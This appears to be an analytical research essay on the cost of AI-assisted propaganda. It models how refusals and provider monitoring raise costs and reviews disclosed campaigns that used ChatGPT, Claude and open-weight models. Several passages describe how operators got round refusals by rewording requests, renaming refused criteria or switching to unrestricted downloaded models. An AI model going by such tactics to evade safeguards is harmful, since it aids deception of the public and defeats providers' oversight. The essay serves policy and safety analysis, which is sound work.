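posts. With averages of 44 cents and 1 cent, $600 of preparation pays for itself after about 1,400 posts.

Musser thought most campaigns would want a person to check each post. That person can prompt the model and review its output α times faster than writing from scratch, and so gets through αL outputs an hour. Each output costs w/(αL) in wages and IC in running costs. Only a share p of the outputs are usable, so the person has to review 1/p of them, on average, to get one usable post. The cost of a usable post is therefore

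(w/(αL) + IC) / p

This is less than w/L whenever

p > 1/α + IC × L/w

Running a model usually costs very little compared with wages, so it saves money roughly when p, the share of outputs that are usable, exceeds 1/α, where α is how many times faster a person reviews text than writes it. If someone reviews six times faster than they write, the model still saves money when they discard nearly five of every six outputs.

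The midpoints of Musser's ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour (w), 15 posts written per hour (L), review six times as fast as writing (α), and a running cost of $0.01 per output (IC). Writing a post by hand takes four minutes and costs 36.5 cents. Reviewing one output takes 40 seconds and costs 6.1 cents, or 7.1 with the running cost. If three-quarters of the outputs are usable, each usable post costs 7.1 / 0.75, or about 9.4 cents. The model breaks even with writing by hand when the usable share (p) is 0.167 + 0.027, or about 0.19.

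| Usable outputs (p) | Cost per usable post | Saving on ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.8 cents | Loss of $3.4 million |
| 25% | 28.3 cents | $0.8 million |
| 50% | 14.2 cents | $2.2 million |
| 75% | 9.4 cents | $2.7 million |
| 89% | 8.0 cents | $2.9 million |
| 100% | 7.1 cents | $2.9 million |

Musser's own average break-even point is higher, at 0.25, with 95% of his draws between 0.12 and 0.51. The difference comes mostly from slow reviewers. He drew α from between 2 and 10, and 1/α averages 0.20 over that range, compared with 0.167 when α is 6. Even so, a model that is usable half the time beats writing by hand in almost every draw, according to CSET's plain-language account.

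The table matters for base models because a model provides most of the saving well before it is fully reliable. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3's base model wrote usable short articles 89% of the time. If it did as well with posts, it would cost less than a cent more per post than a model that never failed. A propagandist who already has a decent base model therefore saves little money by switching to a better or more obedient one.

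The weakest input is α, because Musser had no measurements of propagandists at work and borrowed from studies of programmers who use AI to complete code. In one study, programmers worked about 6% faster overall and accepted a quarter of the suggestions, which implies an α of 4.26, meaning they handled each suggestion 4.26 times faster than they could have written it. Another study implies an α of 9 or more. Judging a tweet may well be quicker than judging code, which could contain an unnoticed bug. But a reviewer who rewrites weak posts instead of rejecting them raises p and lowers α, because each post takes longer.

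### How much money is at stake?

Musser estimates that using a model to produce ten million posts would save a propagandist about $3 million on average if 75% of its output were usable, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Cyber Front Z would probably have saved an amount near the bottom of that range, about $570,000, assuming it paid 9 cents per human-written comment and Musser's other assumptions held.

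Ten million posts is a lot even for a government. Musser estimated from files released by Twitter that actors linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each passed 10 million by the end of 2021, while Russia had reached about 5 million and China 3.9 million. Twitter's releases had long gaps, so the real totals were surely higher. But much of the Saudi and Egyptian output was automated postings from the Quran, which a language model wouldn't have made any cheaper.

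A model saves much less money on a small campaign than on a large one. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which estimates how much computing a disinformation campaign needs, compares campaigns of 1,000 and 1,000,000 tweets. In the midpoint case, a model saves $270 on the smaller campaign and $270,000 on the larger. A lone amateur with a text editor may care more about saving time. Writing 1,000 posts by hand takes about 67 hours, while reviewing enough model output to get 1,000 usable posts takes about 15.

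An organisation also needs a reason to save money. Musser notes that governments have increasingly hired private firms for propaganda work, at a cost of at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020. Such a firm keeps whatever it saves, but a ministry that measures its departments by headcount might prefer to keep paying writers.

### What has changed since 2023

Running a model has become far cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, but list prices have also fallen. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million tokens of output for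 GPT-6 Luna (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At that price, a 40-token post costs $0.00002, about a 120th of the GPT-4 price Musser used. Even with a few hundred tokens of examples in the prompt, the post costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

Even if IC falls to practically nothing, the midpoint cost of a usable post drops only from 9.4 cents to 8.1, and the break-even point from 0.19 to 0.17. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly objected that they had measured the price of cognition but left out the retries and the human who approves the result.

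So removing the reviewer would be the larger change. Suppose a second model discards most of the bad posts before a person sees them, so that 95% of what reaches the person is usable. The cost per post falls to about 6.4 cents. If the person then looks at only one post in ten, it falls to about 0.6 cents. These percentages are invented, but even removing the reviewer altogether can save only another eight cents a post, compared with the 28 cents saved at 2026 prices by moving from writing posts by hand to using a reviewed model.

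*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that fully automated propaganda production is already within reach, even with small models. It mainly measures how consistently a model keeps up an assigned persona. Consistency is useful for running a fake account, but it doesn't show that an editor would have approved the posts. The paper also notes that consistent personas may be easier to detect.

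Checking facts costs more than checking style. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had models write false articles and an AI agent fact-check them. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while the agent's check cost more than 20 cents, much of it for web searches. The paper presents this as a warning to fact-checkers, whose costs are hundreds of times the forger's. But a propagandist could use the same kind of agent to catch errors, such as naming the wrong mayor. At Musser's midpoint wage, 20 cents buys about two minutes of a person's time, so the agent is a cheap way to check an article, though not a tweet, which a person can review for six cents.

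### Accounts and distribution

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument still holds, because it concerns everything else a campaign needs. They compare disinformation to spam, where the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. They had supported this with a paper claiming that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, to put off everyone but the most gullible. They withdrew that support after the researcher Jenna Burrell told them that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Their general point doesn't depend on that paper, because a post that nobody sees has no effect, however little it cost. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run campaigns, counts a post only after a simulated civilian has seen it. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* also argues that false text has been easy to produce for some time, and that changes in distribution deserve more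 concern.

Musser largely agrees about the costs, writing that maintaining a large network of fake accounts is often more expensive than producing the content. He leaves out this expense because he assumes an existing propaganda outlet that has already paid for its accounts and is deciding whether to adopt a model. That assumption seems right for predicting what the outlet will do, but it is less suitable for estimating harm, because platforms keep closing accounts and the outlet has to keep replacing them.

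Kapoor and colleagues make the same objection to his paper. They accept that it shows a fall in the cost of content, but they find no evidence of marginal risk because it doesn't examine whether there is demand for more propaganda, whether the text works in the real world, or whether open-weight models help anyone get past existing defences. They expect distribution costs to outweigh writing costs. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote both this assessment and the article on LLaMA, so the two aren't independent opinions.

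A little arithmetic shows how much the objection matters. The reduction in a campaign's total cost is

writing's share of the total × reduction in writing cost

In the midpoint case, a model reduces writing costs by 74%. If writing is a quarter of the total cost, the campaign becomes about 18% cheaper. The Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget suggests an upper limit. Half of that budget was cash. Even if all the cash had gone to people who only wrote, a model would have saved about 37% of the budget.

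On the same figures, a propagandist with a fixed budget who switches from writers to a model can afford nearly four times as many posts if distribution is free. If distributing each post costs three times as much as writing it by hand did, the budget buys only 23% more posts. The factor of three is a guess, since nobody has published good figures for the cost of distribution. Still, the 23% increase is a more realistic measure of the marginal risk than the 74% discount on writing. Agents that manage accounts as well as write could increase that figure by making distribution cheaper too.

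### Better text, and text that answers back

The cost model treats every usable post as equally good, whoever wrote it, so it probably understates what a propagandist gains from using a language model. Hired writers working in a foreign language produce stilted sentences and translate idioms literally. They also save time by pasting the same text into many posts. Musser's figure for the cost of writing posts by hand already accounts for pasting, because he took it from actual quotas. But repeated text and odd phrasing have often helped investigators link fake accounts, and a language model can avoid both.

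It would then be fairer to compare the model with a fluent writer. If that writer costs $20 an hour, a post written without the model costs $1.33 instead of 36.5 cents, and the model's advantage more than triples. But the person reviewing the output needs to know the language well enough to notice a bad post, so the propagandist still needs some fluent staff.

The case for a model is stronger in conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor think personalised conversation, rather than cheap messages, is probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud. At $5.47 an hour, a hired writer's full attention for a nine-minute conversation, like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, would cost 82 cents. A model can hold the same conversation for a fraction of a cent, because it isn't practical to pay someone to review every reply while the other person waits. A text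 editor can't hold a conversation. The advantage is smaller for base models, because they are prone to drift and no one is there to discard bad replies. The propagandist also still has to find people willing to talk.

### Writers can talk to reporters

Unlike a model, a hired writer can turn down the work, quit, or tell someone about it, and wages don't reflect that difference. A recruit may also turn out to be a reporter. Cyber Front Z offered a job to one from *Fontanka*, who published the pay and the quota, and Musser's figures for both come from that report. Outsiders know much of what they do about the economics of troll farms because troll farms have to recruit.

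A model reduces the number of people who know. With α = 6 and p = 0.75, one reviewer can replace 4.5 writers, so an office of 600 could produce the same number of posts with about 133. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of talking to a journalist in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody talks is

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% with 600 people, and 0.99¹³³ ≈ 26% with 133

The 1% figure is invented, and not all of the Internet Research Agency's 600 employees wrote posts. But as a team shrinks, secrecy improves much faster than payroll falls, and a small team can choose its members more carefully. Three or four people who trust each other could run a campaign that once required hiring strangers.

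A base model on the group's own machine writes quickly, seldom refuses, and sends nothing to anyone outside the group. A text editor is just as private, but three or four people can't type ten million posts. A hosted model is fast enough, but its provider can read the requests. Privacy may be worth almost nothing to a government that does little to hide its troll farms, but it could easily be worth more than 27 cents a post to a political consultant or a company that would be ruined by exposure.

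## Do refusals raise the cost when other models can be downloaded?

Refusals raise the cost, but probably by very little for short posts. A propagandist whose requests are refused too often by a hosted model can switch to the next-cheapest way of getting the text, so safeguards can't add more to the cost than switching does. If a decent open-weight model is available, switching adds a cent or two per post. Safeguards can add more when propagandists don't bother to switch, or when they need something that open-weight models still do badly.

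### Refusals and bans as costs

In Musser's cost formula, a refusal counts as an unusable output. Refusals lower p, the share of outputs that are usable, so someone has to go through more outputs for each post. At the midpoints of his ranges, prompting for and checking one output costs 7.08 cents. If 85% of a hosted model's outputs are usable, each usable post costs 7.08 / 0.85, or 8.3 cents. If the developer trains the model to refuse more often and the usable share falls to 40%, each usable post costs 17.7 cents.

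That is still less than half the 36.5 cents it costs to write a post by hand. Refusals alone make handwriting cheaper only when p falls below 7.08 / 36.5, or about 0.19. If p starts at 0.85, the model would have to refuse about 77% of the requests it could otherwise have met. Some models may refuse that often. In the NATO centre's tests, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet complied too rarely to be worth using, but Grok 4 Fast complied often enough.

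The formula overstates the cost of refusals because it counts 40 seconds of a reviewer's time for every output, and a refusal takes only a second or two to recognise. If a refusal cost only the one-cent running fee, a post would cost about 9.7 cents instead of 17.7 when p is 40%. But retrying only works if the next attempt may succeed, and p is zero for a message that a model always refuses.

Monitoring adds a different cost. Let λ be the chance, per output, that the provider spots the misuse and closes the account, and P the cost of getting back to work afterwards. Musser puts P at between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time, or $6.84 at the midpoint. Each output then carries an expected penalty of Pλ, and a usable post costs

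(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

where w/(αL) is the reviewer's wage per output and IC the cost of running the model once.

| Chance of detection per output (λ) | Cost per post if 85% usable | Cost per post if 40% usable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 cents | 17.7 cents |
| 0.1% | 9.1 cents | 19.4 cents |
| 1% | 16.4 cents | 34.8 cents |
| 4% | 40.5 cents | 86.1 cents |

Refusals and monitoring reinforce each other. The provider sees every request, including those that produce nothing usable, so a propagandist who needs more attempts per post also runs a greater risk of detection per post. A 1% detection rate adds 8 cents to the cost of a post when 85% of the output is usable, and 17 cents when 40% is usable.

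Musser estimates that if a propagandist's only alternative is writing by hand, a provider would need to detect about 4% of outputs (95% range 0.9% to 12%) to deter them completely from using a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time. Monitoring makes hardly any difference at detection rates below 0.1%. A 10% rate would eliminate the savings from using the model, but CSET's plain-language version of the paper describes this as extremely hard to achieve in practice.

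### The cheapest remaining option

Propagandists usually have more than two choices. Musser compares three ways of producing n usable posts, where p₁ is the usable share of a hosted model, p₂ that of an open-weight model, and FC the one-off cost of setting up the open-weight model:

- writing by hand costs n × w/L
- a hosted model costs (n/p₁) × (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)
- an open-weight model costs (n/p₂) × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC

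The propagandist picks whichever is cheapest. The open-weight formula has no Pλ, because nobody is watching.

Suppose 70% of an open-weight model's posts are usable and the model costs nothing to set up. Each usable post then costs 7.08 / 0.70, or 10.1 cents. If refusals raise the hosted model's cost per usable post from 8.3 cents to 17.7, the propagandist switches to the open-weight model, so the cost rises by 1.8 cents instead of 9.4. Training the hosted model to refuse everything would add nothing, because the propagandist switches once fewer than 70% of the hosted model's posts are usable.

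Better monitoring has the same limit, because propagandists can switch to an open-weight model. In this example, the propagandist switches once the provider detects more than 0.22% of outputs, or about one in 450. CSET suggests that a detection rate of roughly 1% may be enough to make propagandists switch. At the midpoint values, that rate would be enough even if the open-weight model were only about half as reliable as the hosted one.

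Leaving set-up costs aside, the most that any safeguard on the hosted model can add to a post is

(w/(αL) + IC) × (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)

where p₁ is now the hosted model's usable share before its developer adds any safeguards. The refusal rate, the detection rate and the penalty don't appear in this expression at all. As a proportion of the original cost, the limit is p₁/p₂ − 1, which is 21% here. Wages and typing speeds cancel out, so the percentage doesn't depend on Musser's uncertain figures for Russian troll farms.

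| Usable share of the open-weight model | Most a safeguard can add per post | On ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (as good as the hosted model) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80% | 0.5 cents | $52,000 |
| 70% | 1.8 cents | $178,000 |
| 50% | 5.8 cents | $583,000 |
| 30% | 15.3 cents | $1.5 million |
| No open-weight model | 28.1 cents | $2.8 million |

The top row may be the realistic one for short text, since even GPT-3's base model produced usable short articles 89% of the time. A propagandist with a base model that good would have no financial reason to use the hosted model, whether or not it refused.

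Some hosted models refuse far less than others. Even if nobody released any weights, users could switch to those models, and a strict developer's refusals would lose much of their effect. The companies hosting the permissive models could still monitor their users and close accounts.

### A figure that doesn't follow from the formula

Musser reports that safeguards would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign if both models were usable more than half the time and the open-weight one was 90% as good as the hosted one. This agrees with the formula. Later in the paper, he estimates a maximum added cost of $740,000, with a 95% range from $44,000 to $3.0 million, if the hosted model is usable 75% of the time and the open-weight one 70% of the time.

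The second estimate, $740,000, seems to be a mistake. A model usable 70% of the time produces 93% as much usable text as one usable 75% of the time. That makes it a closer substitute than in the first case, so the safeguards should add less than $250,000 in costs. The formula gives about $67,000 at the midpoints of Musser's ranges and about $96,000 when averaged over them. Even with the highest wage, the slowest writing and reviewing and the highest running cost he allows, it gives $930,000, so these inputs can't produce the $3.0 million at the top of his range. The average would reach $740,000 only if the open-weight model were usable about 48% of the time.

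A figure of roughly $100,000, or about one cent per post, therefore fits the paper's own assumptions better. The hosted model had saved the propagandist around $3 million in the same campaign. The correction strengthens Musser's conclusion that safeguards impose little cost when open-weight alternatives exist.

### How good is the alternative in December 2026?

When Musser wrote in 2023, developers kept most of the best models behind their own services. The gap between such closed models and the best downloadable ones has since become small. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The lag of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 64 days when its weights came out in early November to about three months on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's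 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability. Closed developers also have stronger unreleased models, but propagandists can't use them.

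None of these studies measures p, and a lag in months doesn't translate directly into a share of usable posts. But a three-month lag matters for a task only if hosted models have become noticeably better at it in the past three months. Hosted models could already write persuasive tweets years ago, so even a ten-month lag should leave p₁ and p₂ nearly equal.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models*, by Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, tests this more directly. It used three small downloadable models and one built into the Chrome browser, all running on ordinary hardware. Each model wrote replies to 180 online debates in the voices of eight invented people, from the far left to the far right. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, even though the models were tuned. The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5 for how well their replies matched the assigned voice when the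 grader saw only the reply and the description of the voice. The choice of model explained at most about 5% of the variation in how well replies kept to the voice or the ideology.

This is good evidence that a propagandist can swap one small model for another, but weaker evidence that the replies were usable, because one of the four models graded them and no person read them for quality. The models also often missed the requested length of about 300 characters. Of the direct replies to the opening post, 3% to 25% came within a fifth of the target, depending on the model. The experiment covered only short replies in English and included no large hosted model for comparison.

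More capable models are also not always more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points, more than those with GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which the researchers believed to be considerably larger. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to maximise engagement. Its posts spread through a social network better than those of GPT-4o or a Llama model 35 times its size. A propagandist able to do this kind of training could have a better tool than the hosted model that refuses, even if the hosted model scores higher on general benchmarks.

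Differences in convenience could matter more than differences in ability. Musser assumes that a person reviews both models' outputs equally fast. If each of the open-weight model's outputs took 50 seconds to review instead of 40, perhaps because the software was clumsier or the drafts needed more fixing, each post would cost 12.3 cents when 70% of outputs were usable. The most that safeguards could add to the cost of a post would then rise from 1.8 cents to 4 cents. Base models are especially likely to have this problem because they are harder to steer.

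### Propagandists who don't switch

Real organisations often stay with a tool that works well enough, even if a cheaper one exists, whereas the analysis so far has assumed a propagandist who always chooses the cheapest option. Musser gives the example of deepfakes, which remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, although some analysts had expected Russia to use them in a "wave" of disinformation. AI-generated images became common in disinformation only when image generators became easy to use, which suggests that propagandists care more about convenience than about what a tool can do in principle.

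He also mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message. Their operators had evidently kept using a model that refused some of their requests, and nobody was checking the output. A refusal harms a campaign like that far more than a wasted 40 seconds would, because the posted message shows everyone that the account is automated.

If some propagandists stay with the hosted model, the average cost of refusals rises. For example, if 30% stay and pay the full 9.4 cents extra, while the other 70% switch and pay 1.8 cents extra, the average increase is about 4 cents. The 30% is made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Musser also suggests that a refusal or a quick ban could deter some propagandists from using language models at all. One who went back to writing by hand would pay 28 cents more per post than with the unrestricted hosted model, so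 even a few such people would raise the average noticeably.

Propagandists who keep using a chatbot that refuses, instead of downloading another model, are probably not the most dangerous ones. A government agency that expects to publish millions of posts has good reason to compare its options and can hire someone to run a downloaded model. Amateurs and small contractors are more likely to use whichever chatbot they already know.

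A few propagandists will instead avoid hosted models even when these are cheaper. Musser's P covers only the time lost in opening a new account, but a provider that catches a covert campaign may also expose it. If exposure would cost $10,000, the propagandist in the earlier example would switch to a downloaded model even if the provider detected only about one in 660,000 outputs. The switch would still cost only 1.8 cents a post. Olejnik argues that covert operations can't safely rely on someone else's servers. If so, refusals by hosted models cost them nothing extra.

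### Set-up costs and small campaigns

Musser uses $600 as an example of what it might cost to download an open-weight model and train it for the task. In the earlier example, the open-weight model saves 7.6 cents per post compared with the hosted model that refuses, so the savings cover the $600 after about 7,900 posts. A smaller campaign would spend less by using the hosted model, despite its refusals.

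The refusals then have their full effect, but they add little to the cost. They add less than $750 over 7,900 posts, and about $94 and 15 hours of work for a campaign of 1,000 posts. This could discourage someone working alone in the evenings, who may care more about the time than the money, but it wouldn't deter an organisation with paid staff. CSET likewise expects some small or decentralised campaigns to keep using hosted models even when they know the provider is monitoring them.

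The break-even point is much higher when the provider relies on monitoring instead of refusals. Musser considers two models that each produce usable output 85% of the time, where the provider of the hosted model detects 0.1% of outputs. The $600 then pays for itself after roughly 130,000 outputs, with a 95% range from 38,000 to 420,000. He gives 250,000 elsewhere for almost the same case, but his formula gives a figure close to 130,000. Either number of outputs is small for a state campaign but large for an individual.

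Money may be the smaller part of what set-up requires. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that very likely runs altered Llama models on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund. The network published some articles with the model's comments to the operator still in them. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it follow instructions less consistently, which would lower p₂. A base model, or an unaltered open-weight model that seldom refuses such requests, wouldn't have this particular problem.

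A state could also train its own model, which would limit the effect of safeguards even if companies stopped releasing weights. Musser puts the price at $4.6 million, based on an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train. The model would pay for itself after roughly 310 million outputs if the only alternatives were monitored OpenAI models, and after about 410 million if the state could instead adapt an existing open-weight model for $600. The Chinese government writes an estimated 448 million social media comments a year, but the work is split among many separate offices, and none would recover the cost alone.

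### Tasks where the gap still matters

Safeguards can add only a little difficulty to producing short posts, because many models write them well. They can add more to work that only the best hosted models can do. Mozilla's September 2026 edition uses data from the evaluation group METR to compare open and closed models by the length of task they can complete. Both kinds are good enough for tasks that take up to eight hours. Closed models can also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models reach that level about four months later.

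A post takes only four minutes to write by hand, so the choice of model hardly matters. It might matter more for planning a campaign and running its accounts for days without supervision. Suppose a hosted model without safeguards succeeded at that job 60% of the time and the best open-weight model 20% of the time. Switching to the open-weight model would take three times as many attempts, so safeguards could triple the propagandist's cost. If checking a failed attempt took hours, the propagandist might use people instead. These percentages are invented, but the same calculation applies to any task where someone can judge the result and try again.

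The simulated influence campaigns in Anthropic's tests are probably work of this kind. If a model refuses to help with one, a propagandist may be unable to get the same help elsewhere until open-weight models can do the work. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

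## Which models have real campaigns used, and with what effect?

The campaigns investigators have caught mostly used ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often for translation, editing and office paperwork. Two state-linked campaigns also appear to have run open-weight models on their own machines. Most campaigns reached few real people, and the exceptions usually had a broadcaster, a popular account or a willing editor who spread their material.

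### A refused plan and its sequel

The most informative case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia.

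The user already had a six-part outline and asked ChatGPT to turn it into a plan. The outline included posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi, emailing complaints to politicians while posing as foreign residents, stirring up anger over living costs and American tariffs, and praising conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user dropped the subject.

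At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which described a campaign against Takaichi that was already running. The report covered five of the outline's six topics, all but Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI then searched for the campaign online. A hashtag named in the report had appeared on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another company's image generator. In November, accounts began using a second hashtag with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. ChatGPT would probably have caught the awkward phrasing of the first, so the refusal may have made the campaign slightly less polished,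 but this is a guess.

The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and may not have delayed it at all. This is roughly what the cost argument predicts for an organisation with plenty of staff and other models to choose from.

The campaign failed anyway. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no engagement. The user reported that the platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Some posts that did better may have been removed with those accounts, but closing the accounts seems to have hurt the campaign much more than the refusal did.

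The user's other reports described a far larger effort called "cyber special operations". One draft claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. According to OpenAI, the reports referred to using AI, mainly open-weight models on local machines, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. A monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and the teams may not have relied on the models they tried. But DeepSeek-R1 would be a sensible choice, since it wrote misinformation for about three-quarters of the prompts in the NATO centre's tests.

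More text didn't bring much of an audience. The user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had over 300 shares or comments.

Some of the other tactics may have worked better, and they hardly needed a language model. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and had also created dozens of fake accounts in his name. OpenAI couldn't verify the complaints, but in late November X was restricting his real account, and a search for his name brought up the fake accounts. The user also said that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

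### Campaigns that stayed with ChatGPT

Many propagandists use hosted models, whose providers monitor users, though they have little reason to if a downloaded model can write posts about as well.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first seemed to belong to a private technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff used ChatGPT to write short comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. The second group asked ChatGPT for cartoons and large batches of comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI describes only one clear refusal, when the first group asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as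 Teacher Li.

Many Americans sincerely complain about data centres and electricity bills, so these comments were deceptive only because their supposed authors were invented. OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Much of what propagandists ask for falls into this zone.

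OpenAI rated the June campaigns Category One on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads. Category One material stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the community where it was posted, while Category Four material is carried by mainstream media. The scale measures only spread, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone believed the material.

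OpenAI found it ironic that Chinese operators had used an American model to criticise American AI, and said it couldn't tell why they had. Convenience is one plausible reason. The operators evidently thought ChatGPT was worth some trouble, since OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China and they used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach it.

In August, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign in which ChatGPT had a smaller role. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an Israel-based community of experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI mentions no refusals.

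OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to named experts and found that 34 were copies of work published by other people. Copying articles costs less than generating them with a language model, and the copied text is real scholarship. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Other pages seemed to be machine translations. One called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, a mistake ChatGPT would probably have avoided.

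The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

### The two widest-reaching cases

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two campaigns that went further. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the campaign from Russia in Category Five and the one from Iran in Category Four.

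The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind it, and wrote much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording about the water supply to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

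But they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI learned about the stunt with the widest reach from one of these reports. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland. This kind of hoax predates language models, and the operators could have forged a letter to a school without one.

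The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

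Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranians time but also made their writing sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago. This is probably the best public evidence that a language model improved a campaign's results. The evidence is limited because one of the outlets, Daily Kos, hosted the articles in a section where anyone can post without review, and Johnson notes that the published stories often drew few comments or reactions.

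### Nine campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted. The operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Anthropic's most capable ones.

| Operator, as Anthropic describes it | What Claude did | Refusals or objections described | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | Refused to name real people as militants | 4 |
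| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote or slanted articles in about 20 languages | None | 2 |
| Istanbul technology company working on Malaysia | Voter targeting, software for fake accounts, invented dossiers | Refused or partly refused several requests | 2 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Marked some claims as unverified | Not rated |
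| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | None | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Batches of invented news | None | 3 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts, and private chats in an activist's name | None | 2 |
| Marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 political tweets | None | 1 |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, UN testimony, files on critics | None | 3 |

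When Claude did refuse, the operators generally reworded the request. The Turkish company negotiated milder wording and continued building the same system. In the Central African case, Claude also objected to scoring radio staff by their politics, so the operator kept the criterion under a neutral name.

But one of the refusals probably mattered. The Central African operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and a false accusation of that kind could get someone killed. When Claude declined, the operator used anonymous sources instead. The operator could have added the names by hand, but Anthropic describes no sign of this.

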